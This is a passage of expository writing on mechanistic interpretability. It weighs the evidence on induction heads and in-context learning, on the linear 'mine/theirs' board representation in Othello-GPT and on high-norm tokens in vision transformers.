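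Elhage and colleagues checked the mechanism by examining the weights. The matrix U·W_OV·E has a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens, far too many to read, so they summarized it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, and that number is the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue here means that some combination of tokens raises its own probability.

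In a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) makes each token raise its own score most, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 2. The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (3, 0) makes each token raise only the other's score, and its eigenvalues are 3 and −3. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives 1 for the first matrix and 0 for the second. This statistic can mislead. The matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it also gives 1, but its first token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues accept that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, but think they are quite strong evidence of it.

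The proposed mechanism requires positive eigenvalues in both the matrix that copies tokens and the one that matches the current token against the previous-token head's output. When the researchers plotted every head by these two measures, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are high. They considered whether this was circular, since they had picked out the induction heads by the strength of their connection to the previous-token head. But a strong connection could just as easily have had mostly negative or mixed eigenvalues, so selecting heads this way did not guarantee the result.

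Redwood, the research organisation that developed causal scrubbing, trained its own two-layer models and tested the circuit by replacing each head's attention with an idealized version. Adam Scherlis reports the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The researchers measured how much of each head's usefulness remained, compared with removing the head altogether. For the previous-token head, attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99 percent of its usefulness. For the induction head, the simple rule in the table above recovered only about 65 percent. Allowing the head to match on two preceding tokens as well as one recovered another 10 percent.

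The strict rule therefore describes the stripe well but doesn't fully describe the head. Even with the longer match, a quarter of the head's usefulness remains unexplained. It makes sense that a longer match helps because, as Nanda points out, a second occurrence of "red cat found in" is much stronger evidence about the next word than a second occurrence of "in".

### A bump in the loss curve

The larger claim began with a different plot, the curve of a model's loss during training. A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers routinely plot the average loss over training, and it normally falls along a smooth curve. In their contributions list, Olsson and colleagues credit Olah with first discovering a small bump in this curve for a two-layer model and with connecting the bump to in-context learning.

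In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier text, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as

average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

In the models they studied, this difference was below 0.15 at first, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 early in training, after the models had processed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability (e^0.4) at position 500 as at position 50. The bump and the heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had neither the bump nor the abrupt rise.

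The bump in the loss curve shows when the model changed, but not what changed inside it. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, and gave six arguments that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. The heads and in-context learning appear together during training. Changing when the heads can form changes when in-context learning appears, and removing them from small models removes much of those models' in-context learning. Some of the heads also do more abstract things than copying. The known mechanism of induction heads should improve predictions late in a text. Finally, the measurements look similar in small and large models.

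The team also looked at which individual predictions changed during the bump, using the same Harry Potter paragraph. Models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when it recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Almost any improvement in a model could help it predict a repeated name, but only something like induction would be expected to cause the "Mrs Potter" error, so the error is more informative. Both examples come from one paragraph of one book, and the team presents them as an anecdote.

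Timing alone leaves an obvious alternative. Perhaps the models learned at that moment to combine heads across layers, and induction heads were just one of many results. Olsson and colleagues raise this themselves, and one of their experiments partly answers it. They changed the keys in every head to

kⱼ ← s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. Each key can now include information about the preceding token, so a single layer can perform induction. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. A one-layer model has no second layer to combine with the first, so combining heads in general can't explain its improvement. The new keys might have helped in some other way, though, because any rule that depends on two neighbouring tokens becomes easier to learn.

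### Removing heads from small models

The ablations are the best evidence in the paper. In small models without neuron layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the bump until the end of training. Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. This can happen because the score is a difference between two losses. If a damaged model is worse at ordinary prediction, copying from the context can improve its predictions more.

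The test can't show how much the induction heads depend on the previous-token head. When the team removed a head's output, they kept the attention patterns of all later heads as they were in the intact model, so removing the previous-token head didn't change the induction heads' attention. Evidence for that dependence has to come from Redwood's experiments and the weights.

Models people use also have layers of neurons, and there the conclusion is less secure. In-context learning could come from heads and neurons working together, so the loss from removing a head needn't be the head's own contribution. The largest models in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the team did no ablations on the full-scale models because of the cost. They also had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each of these models from different points in training, compared with 200 for the small ones. With so few points,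 two changes can easily seem to happen together. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with neurons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

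### Heads that translate

Copying names and phrases doesn't obviously explain the more impressive things large models do with context, such as translating a sentence or picking up a new task from examples. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models use a looser rule, in which the earlier tokens only have to resemble the current ones. They looked for heads that do this in their 13-billion-parameter model.

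One head scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens and also took part in translating between English, French and German. On a text that gives the same sentences in each language, it attends from a word to the word that comes next in the earlier version. The stripe in the attention pattern is still visible but not straight, because word order and the number of tokens differ between languages. The head's copying score was only 0.20, and the team suspects that later layers must process its output further.

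Another head handled an invented task in which each line contained two words that followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal, and ended with a number for the template. At the end of a new line, the head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines with the same template, compared with about 25 percent if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" also contains the word "bird".

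These cases make the larger claim more believable, because the same heads that copy random tokens also do something more abstract. But the team chose the examples as illustrations, so we can't infer from them what share of in-context learning such heads provide. Nobody had traced how the abstract version works in the weights, either.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

The score also misses most of the difference between weak and strong models. After the bump, it was about 0.4 for every model, from tiny two-layer models to the one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score only measures from token 50 onward.

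Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. Olsson and colleagues chose their broader measure because it didn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour. Induction heads could explain most of the in-context learning captured by this measure but little of few-shot learning.

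*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads. The output of a function vector head represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite, rather than a particular token to copy. The two groups share few heads, and the function vector heads are usually slightly deeper in the network. But heads that score highly on one measure also tend to score fairly highly on the other, so removing the top induction heads may also remove some of the other mechanism. When removing heads of one type, the researchers therefore kept any that scored in the top 2 percent on the other measure. They concluded that function vector heads drive few-shot learning.

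*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text. Switching off the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores substantially reduced in-context learning, while switching off random heads caused only a small drop. The comparison with random heads is a good control for general damage. However, because the researchers grouped heads by prefix matching, the top group may include some function vector heads, so the drop can't be attributed to induction alone.

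*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports heads with prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in all eight of the small public models it studied, where a random head would score about 0.01. In the smallest model, Pythia-70m, removing the top induction head changed the score on a test of copying repeated sequences by 1.41, but removing the neuron layer at the same depth changed it by 2.16. Induction heads should look most important on this task. The paper therefore claims only that induction circuits play a causal part, not that attention matters more than the neurons.

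*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measures both kinds of in-context learning in three models: an ordinary transformer, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. When the models predicted ordinary text, the damage from removing function vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the models with added or repeated layers, removing induction heads eventually did more damage than removing function vector heads.

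That is roughly what one would expect from the mechanism, because a long text offers more earlier passages to match, whereas a few examples are enough to identify a task. It also explains how both groups could be right about what they measured, since Olsson and colleagues used a score that measures improvement far into a text, where induction heads help most.

Later work supports the claim about the circuit, with two amendments: the heads often match on more than one preceding token, and they seem to be built differently in some models. The evidence only partly supports the claim about their role. Induction heads provide nearly all the measured in-context learning in small attention-only models and contribute to it in larger ones, particularly late in long texts. Nobody has shown that they provide most of it in large models, and for few-shot learning the evidence now favours function vector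 heads.

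## The board state inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, yet researchers can read the position of every disc from its activations. Two discoveries led to this result, and a picture prompted only the second. In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to test whether the network represents the board. They found that it does, but concluded that the representation is non-linear, meaning that no single direction in the activations stands for a black disc on a given square. Five months later, while studying one neuron, Neel Nanda noticed a pattern that overturned this conclusion.

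Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an eight-by-eight board. Black and white take turns adding a disc, which must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board, so reconstructing a position from a list of moves takes a lot of work.

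### Probes before pictures

Li and colleagues asked whether language models only memorize correlations between words or also represent the process that produces the text. A game suits this question because anyone can compute the true board position after each move. The team trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that a player can fill. Nothing in the input showed which squares are neighbours.

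After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorization, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the network without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent, so the network must have learned something more general than a list of games.

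The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix and applies the softmax. A non-linear probe has an extra step in the middle:

softmax(W₁ · ReLU(W₂ · x))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. These are the lowest error rates for each kind of probe across the network's layers:

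| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time. The linear probes were wrong less often, but they did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one.

A non-linear probe can do some computing of its own, so the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises this caution about the experiment. The untrained network is a good check because its activations also preserve some information about the moves. If the probe could compute the board from that information, it should have succeeded there too. But the check doesn't rule out that the trained network computes most of what is needed and the probe does the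 last step.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information. They changed the activations until the probe reported a different board, B′, by repeating the step

x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. They edited several layers in a row, since later layers could otherwise recover the original board from activations that nobody had edited. If the network uses the represented board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on B′.

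The network's predictions nearly always matched the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the team counted an average of 0.12 wrongly predicted or wrongly omitted moves per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board could never occur in legal play, so the network couldn't have learned what to do from its training games. It averaged 0.06 errors on these. This is strong evidence of the fourth grade, and the team obtained it without visual inspection.

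They did draw pictures afterwards. One kind colours each square by how much the probability of the predicted move falls when the network's representation of that square is edited. For the network trained on random games, the squares that stand out are almost exactly those that make the move legal. For the one trained on championship games, many other squares matter too, as we would expect if it had learned something about good play. Another plot shows the probes' weights as one point per square, with neighbouring squares joined. It looks somewhat like a board, but so does the plot for the untrained network, though that one is more jumbled. All these pictures depended on probes that classified discs as black or white, so they were unlikely to reveal that the network uses a different distinction.

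### A neuron that fired every other move

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) is Nanda's unusually complete account of his work, including its false starts. He was suspicious of the original method because gradient descent through a non-linear probe is powerful enough to push a network into states it would never normally enter. He also expected networks to represent features as directions, and a clear exception would have undermined much of his approach. He gave himself a weekend and got the main results in about 20 hours.

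He first measured how much each layer's output directly raised or lowered the scores of possible moves. Some layers clearly mattered more than others, but this didn't tell him what to try next. He then plotted attention patterns and studied them, but learned almost nothing. He noticed that some heads attended only to every other move, counting back from the current one, but drew no conclusion from it. Later he plotted how the attention patterns changed between two similar games and again saw nothing interesting. He noticed the alternating bands in those plots only when he wrote up the work.

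Activation patching was more productive. Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version that differed only in the last move. He labels the squares from A0 to H7, and the change made a move to C0 illegal. He then copied activations from the original run into the altered one and measured how far the network's score for C0 returned to its original value:

recovery = (patched score − altered score) / (original score − altered score)

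If C0 scores 9 in the original run and 1 in the altered one, a patched score of 7 recovers 75 percent of the difference. There are about 16,000 neurons, so he tried only those whose activations had changed most. Patching just one of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393), recovered 75 percent of the difference.

When he did the reverse and copied single neurons from the altered run into the original one, he found that none was necessary, including this one. Training had included dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each step and so encourages the network to develop backups. The 75 percent figure also comes from one pair of games. But the result gave him a reason to look closely at one neuron out of thousands, which the attention patterns had not.

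He ran 50 games through the network and took the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, that activated the neuron most. He then averaged these boards, counting a black disc as 1, a white disc as −1 and an empty square as 0. This average can hide a pattern. If D1 holds a black disc in 15 of the positions and a white disc in the other 15, its average is 0, and the plot looks the same as if D1 were always empty.

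Nanda doesn't remember exactly how he got past this, but he thinks he combined two observations. A heatmap showed that the neuron fired on every other move within a game, on black's turns in some games and on white's in others. Some of the top examples also had black on D1 and white on E2, while others had the colours swapped. He therefore reversed the signs on alternate moves, so that 1 and −1 distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. The new average showed that D1 always belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

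C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal. If C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds the player's own, then a disc on C0 would trap the one on D1, so the move is legal. The neuron seemed to detect this arrangement for whichever player was about to move. A few other neurons also looked tidy only with the signs reversed. Neel Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He was late for work and decided to train new probes without studying more neurons first.

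### Why a probe for black and white fails

Suppose the network represents two things in separate directions. The number m is +1 if the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). The number t is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. There are four cases:

| About to move | Disc on the square | m | t | Is the disc black? |
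|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 | No |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | No |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | Yes |

A linear probe for "black" computes a·m + b·t + c and classifies a disc as black if the result is positive. For the two black discs, a + b + c and −a − b + c must both be positive. Their sum is 2c, so c must be positive. For the two white discs, −a + b + c and a − b + c must both be negative. Their sum is also 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of a, b and c can satisfy both conditions, even though the network represents everything needed to determine the colour.

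The extra step in a non-linear probe solves the problem. The formula

ReLU(m + t − 1) + ReLU(−m − t − 1)

gives 1 for both black discs and 0 for both white ones. Nanda suspects that the original non-linear probes had learned to combine the two facts in roughly this way. If so, the network had done nearly all the work and the probe had done the last step.

The explanation also fits the size of the original errors. A linear probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. If it did this perfectly but guessed every disc's colour at random, it would be wrong on 23.5 percent of squares, which is half of the 47 percent that hold discs. The linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on the random-game network had error rates between 20.4 and 23.1 percent, so they identified colour hardly better than chance.

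Within black's turns, t is constant, so m is enough to identify a black disc, and the same holds within white's turns with the sign of m reversed. If the idea is right, a linear probe trained only on alternate moves should work, and the probes for black's and white's turns should be nearly opposite.

### From one weekend to a benchmark

Both predictions were correct. Nanda's probes for alternate moves were almost perfectly accurate. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once he swapped the labels, though less well in the corners. He made the task a little easier by leaving out the first and last five moves of each game.

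For his first intervention, he took the activations after layer 4 and reversed the sign of their component along the "mine" direction for one square. The network then predicted moves that were legal with that disc flipped. This edit is much simpler than gradient descent through a probe. But some squares needed a larger change or an edit at layer 3, and the newly legal moves usually got lower probabilities than moves that were already legal. He called these case studies the weakest part of his investigation.

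Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tested the idea systematically. They trained one probe on all moves with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and compared its accuracy with that of probes for black and white:

| Probe | First layer tested | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2% | 75.0% |
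| Non-linear, black or white | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9% | 99.6% |

With the right labels, the simpler probe did better than the more powerful one. The team repeated the intervention on 1,000 positions by adding the probe's direction to the activations at every layer. When they flipped a disc, the model made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which the original study hadn't tried. Erasing produced 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

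This paper returned to the alternating bands as evidence. Some attention heads in the first layer attend only to the current player's own moves and others only to the opponent's, which is useful for a network that represents discs as mine and theirs. The bands were visible in attention plots that Nanda made before he found the neuron, but he learned nothing from them until he had the idea from elsewhere.

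Nanda and colleagues also used the weights to explain part of how the network identifies empty squares. A filled square never becomes empty again, so the network only has to record which moves have occurred. Attention heads in the first layer carry this information forward from earlier moves. The vector these heads write for a played square points roughly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. Working out whose disc is on a square is much harder, and the researchers did not trace that computation in the same way.

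A more recent paper suggests that the separate directions are part of a tidier structure. A linear probe uses 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states, and treats them as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector rₛ for each square and one vector f꜀ for each state. The score for square s being in state c is

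rₛᵀ · B · f꜀

where B is a matrix that the probe computes linearly from the activations. This probe reached 99 percent accuracy with a little over half as many parameters as the ordinary one, and interventions with it worked almost perfectly. The researchers could also recover the ordinary probe's directions from its parameters. Any probe built this way will produce separate vectors for squares and states, so their existence proves little. But the constraint could easily have reduced accuracy, and it hardly did.

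When Lee and colleagues plotted the square vectors in three dimensions, the points formed a saddle, with the board's rows along one curve and its columns along another. In a plot of one position, the four central squares stood apart from the rest because, under the rules, they are never empty. Unlike the earlier plots of probe weights, these came after strong evidence that the probe behind them matched something the network uses.

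### A prediction from theory

The representation's linearity could also be predicted without visual inspection. Nanda learned afterwards that Olah had discussed the original result with Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers. As Nanda understood it, Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly non-linear. Olah made his prediction before seeing the result that confirmed it.

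The prediction rests on the fact that most of a transformer's operations are matrix multiplications, which can easily pick out any combination of features that the network represents as directions. Later layers would find a non-linear code harder to use. Nanda had been leaning towards a linear representation for the same reason.

Nothing in Nanda's account suggests that the theory had identified the directions, though. It implied that the board was linear in some form but not which form, and the obvious one had already failed. Nanda got the particular labels to try from looking at the neuron. Someone could also have reached them by thinking about the game, because the rules treat the players alike and one network predicts moves for both. Haoxing Du had already made the same observation about networks that play Go. A researcher who routinely trained separate probes on odd and even moves would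 have found the answer without looking at any neuron. Visual inspection was therefore a quick way to reach a hypothesis that other methods could have supplied, and theory gave Nanda a reason to keep looking for it.

### The neuron was harder to explain than the board

The idea that the network represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" has held up better than the first description of the neuron that inspired it. If L5N1393 detects that C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, it should make the network more likely to predict C0. It does, but it also slightly raises the score for D1, which can't be a legal move if a disc is already there.

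Nanda then plotted the neuron's full range of activations, as researchers had done for curve detectors and for neurons in CLIP. Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the diagonal pattern, but many positions with the pattern produced negative activations, so the pattern seems necessary but not sufficient for a high activation. He thought the neuron might have a single, more specific meaning that he hadn't worked out. The top examples had led him to an incomplete description of the neuron and a correct insight into how the network represents every square.

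Another of his plots misled him for a while. It compared the output weights of some layer 4 neurons with the probe's "empty" directions, and each neuron seemed to detect only that one particular square was empty. He was excited and planned to publish the plot, but then realized it made no sense, because a network can compute which squares are empty in its first layer, making such neurons in layer 4 unnecessary.

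Moves to occupied squares are illegal, so if the network gives a move a high score, that square must be empty. The probe had therefore partly learned to read the network's move scores. The neurons matched the directions for move scores even more closely than they matched the "empty" directions. The researcher avoided the mistake because he knew the game. In a language model, where nobody knows the steps in advance, he might well have believed the same plot.

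### How the network computes the board

Whether a readable board amounts to a "world model" depends on the definition. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) defines a world model as an internal state that changes approximately as the real process does and from which the model's predictions follow. The interventions give good evidence that the predictions follow from the internal state, since changing the represented board changes the predicted moves as the rules require. It is less clear whether that state changes approximately as the real game does.

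Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, as a person following a game does. It has only eight layers, and an activation can use previous positions in the sequence only through the results of earlier layers. This leaves too few steps to take the finished board from the previous move, apply the latest move and repeat this for 60 moves. The model has to work out the board after every move at the same time, largely from partial results.

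In 2024, researchers studying how Othello-GPT computes the board state reported that it probably uses many local rules. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fires if the latest move was to A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 was not the opponent's disc to begin with. Later layers usually correct the mistake.

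The group found similar rules for choosing moves. They counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, and found that neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected about 75 percent of them almost perfectly. When they ablated such neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5 percent, while other moves hardly changed. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT is a "bag" of independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

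Most of this finding concerns how the network computes and uses the board state. It is sometimes used against the claim that the network has a world model, but a network that applies many special rules may still represent the board accurately. The heuristics do give a reason to expect failures in unusual positions, where too few rules apply or the rules conflict.

Nanda and colleagues had already found that the network doesn't always need the full board. From about mid-game, it sometimes settles on the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board correctly, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. As the board fills up, the remaining empty squares are more likely to all be legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the network's internal board state still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with an average of 0.11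 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

### Boards in other networks

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier work found linear representations of the board in transformers of different sizes, even those with one layer and one attention head, and that the representations were stronger in deeper networks.

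Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that didn't rely on probes, because a probe may pick up accidental correlations and doesn't show how the information about different squares fits together. They trained seven language models on Othello games. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 3 to 6 percent of the predictions were illegal.

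To compare two models, they looked for a matrix W that minimizes

‖W · F₁ − F₂‖

where F₁ and F₂ hold the two models' activations for the same games. A good match means that the models represent the games in similar ways. The similarity scores on random games ranged from about 73 to 97 percent, and the researchers call this the most solid evidence so far that such models represent the board.

That conclusion seems too strong. Two models trained on the same games could agree because both represent which squares are occupied, or how far the game has progressed, without representing which player's disc is on each square. The researchers also made the comparison with models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, those models' top predictions were illegal between 27 and 38 percent of the time, so they almost certainly did not represent the board accurately. Yet their similarity scores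 were high, which suggests that the scores depend largely on something other than an accurate representation of the board.

Yuan and Søgaard also drew boards that highlight the squares whose vectors are closest to that of the predicted move. In their examples, the closest square is next to the predicted one. This is weak evidence that the models represent the layout of the board, because neighbouring squares tend to become playable at similar times. The interventions on Othello-GPT are much better evidence, because general similarity between games wouldn't be enough to predict which moves become legal when one disc changes colour.

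### Does the board help with a new task?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious challenge. They argue that a network that has learned a world model should use it when learning something new. A physicist who understands gravity can apply that understanding to an unfamiliar problem, and a network with a model of the Othello board should likewise learn other facts about the board more easily.

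They assigned a 0 or a 1 at random to each board, trained the network further on a small sample of games with these labels, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels and measured two things. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, the predictions should agree. If they lead to different boards, the predictions should often differ. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

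| Transformer | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No training on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training the network to predict Othello moves did not improve the first measure and made the second worse. The trained network often gave the same answer for different boards. This was more common when the two boards had the same legal moves, so the team concluded that the network groups boards by what can happen next.

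They also trained Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, to output the board. Its boards often contained mistakes, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. This can happen because a disc that isn't part of any line a player could trap can have either colour without changing which moves are legal.

These results are compatible with the interventions, which tested something different. Li and colleagues edited discs whose colour affected the legal moves, so their benchmark couldn't show whether the network uses information about other discs. Linear probes classify 99.6 percent of squares correctly, which shows that the network has this information, but a network can represent a fact without relying on it when it learns a new task.

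Random labels are also an unusually demanding test. A network that represents 64 squares separately has no simple way to single out one whole board, and it would tend to give similar answers for boards that differ by a disc or two. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this objection with more natural tasks, such as deciding which colour has more discs. Networks that did better on the original test also did better on these tasks, so the test seems to measure something useful. The results support the narrower conclusion that training on legal moves doesn't by itself make a network rely on the board when it later learns other tasks.

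### Rules, training data and ordinary language

A network's behaviour also depends on the games it learned from. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa's team on a network trained on championship games. When two different openings led to the same board, the network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after the other. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal moves made most of its games invalid. The network trained on random games didn't have these problems.

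This fits the original probe results, in which the board was much harder to read from the championship-trained network. That network was trained on about 140,000 games instead of 20 million, and the games followed sensible strategies, so it could often predict the next move from familiar sequences. Such sequences are much less useful for predicting random play. Either the number of games or their variety could explain the difference, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

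Cao and colleagues also found that the better network follows the rules less closely as the game goes on, with the total probability it gives to illegal moves rising to 7.1 percent by move 58. The original error rate of 0.01 percent is consistent with this because it counts only the network's single most likely move, but it makes the network's knowledge of the rules look more exact than it is. Nanda and colleagues had also seen their board probes become less accurate late in the game, but couldn't tell whether the network was failing to compute the board or no longer needed it.

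It is also uncertain how far the findings about Othello-GPT apply to ordinary language models. Nanda estimates that the board takes up about 128 of the 512 dimensions in the residual stream. That is a large share, but the network's only task is to predict legal moves, and the board contains all the information it needs. A language model that occasionally has to continue a game of chess could use methods that take fewer resources, such as finding the last place in the text where a piece moved. Nanda therefore takes Othello-GPT as proof that a network trained only to predict the next token can develop a model of the process behind its data, but he thinks researchers must examine language models directly to find out whether they do so too.

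## Stray bright patches in the attention maps of vision transformers

In the attention maps of several vision transformers, a few isolated patches of empty background were far brighter than the object in the photograph. These patches looked like a fault, whereas curve detectors and the "mine" and "theirs" directions in Othello-GPT had made sense to the people who discovered them. Researchers now know how some of these networks produce the patches and can move them at will, but they still disagree about what the patches are for.

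### One row of the attention pattern

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches. If each patch is 14 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels wide gives a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. The network multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds another vector that encodes the patch's position. It processes these 256 tokens together with the class token, which stands for the whole image. Each token can receive information from the tokens after it as well as those before it, unlike in a language model.

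The attention map is the class token's row of the attention pattern, reshaped into the image's grid of patches. It shows how much the class token attends to each patch in the last layer, usually averaged over the heads. If the class token attended equally to all 256 patches, each would get a weight of about 0.004. A background patch with a weight of 0.3 is nearly 80 times as bright as it would be under equal attention, and on a colour scale that includes it, the rest of the image looks almost black.

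### A disappointing score and a strange map

Meta's DINO, released in 2021, learned from unlabeled photographs. Its attention maps picked out the main object so cleanly that a program called LOST could use the network's internal vectors to find objects in new images. DINO's successor, DINOv2, was excellent at tasks such as estimating depth, but LOST worked badly with it. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) presents LOST's poor performance as the first clue that something was wrong. The attention maps then showed bright spots in the background for DINOv2 but not for DINO.

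The team found similar spots in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DeiT-III, which learned from labelled images, so DINO was the exception. According to Darcet and colleagues, the maps of vision transformers before DINO weren't clean either, so the comparison with DINO probably made the spots look like a fault.

To measure the spots, the team computed the length, or norm, of each patch's final vector,

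‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

In the largest DINOv2 model, most token norms were below 100, but a separate group was far higher. The team set a threshold of 150 by hand, and 2.37 percent of tokens, or about six in a grid of 256, exceeded it. These high-norm tokens first stood out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes had them.

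In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work and found that bright patches and high norms don't always go together. The two match closely in the largest DINOv2 model, but in the next size they tested, a patch with an ordinary norm can dominate the attention map. They also found high-norm tokens in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so a network doesn't have to be large to have them.

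High-norm tokens tend to appear where the image is repetitive. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours at the start of the network and found that the patches that later became high-norm tokens were unusually similar to their neighbours. They also plotted how often each grid position held a high-norm token and saw unexpected vertical stripes, which they traced to a step in DINOv2's training code that resized the table of position vectors without smoothing it. With smoothing, the stripes disappeared but the high-norm tokens remained, mostly near the edges, where photographs tend to show background.

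### What the high-norm tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to see what information the high-norm tokens hold. One probe identified a patch's exact position 41.7 percent of the time from ordinary tokens, but only 22.8 percent of the time from high-norm tokens. Another probe, which reconstructed a patch's pixels, also made larger errors on high-norm tokens. The network had apparently discarded much of the information about these patches.

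The team then chose one patch token at random from each image and trained a classifier to identify the whole image from it. These are some of the accuracies:

| Task | Class token | High-norm token | Ordinary patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Aircraft models | 87.3% | 79.1% | 17.1% |
| Car models | 91.5% | 85.2% | 10.8% |

A patch of blank sky doesn't show which model of aircraft is in the picture, so its token can be this informative only if the network has copied information into it. The difference is small on ImageNet, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found a larger one on that dataset with a DINOv2 model of the same size (68.3 percent against 50.0).

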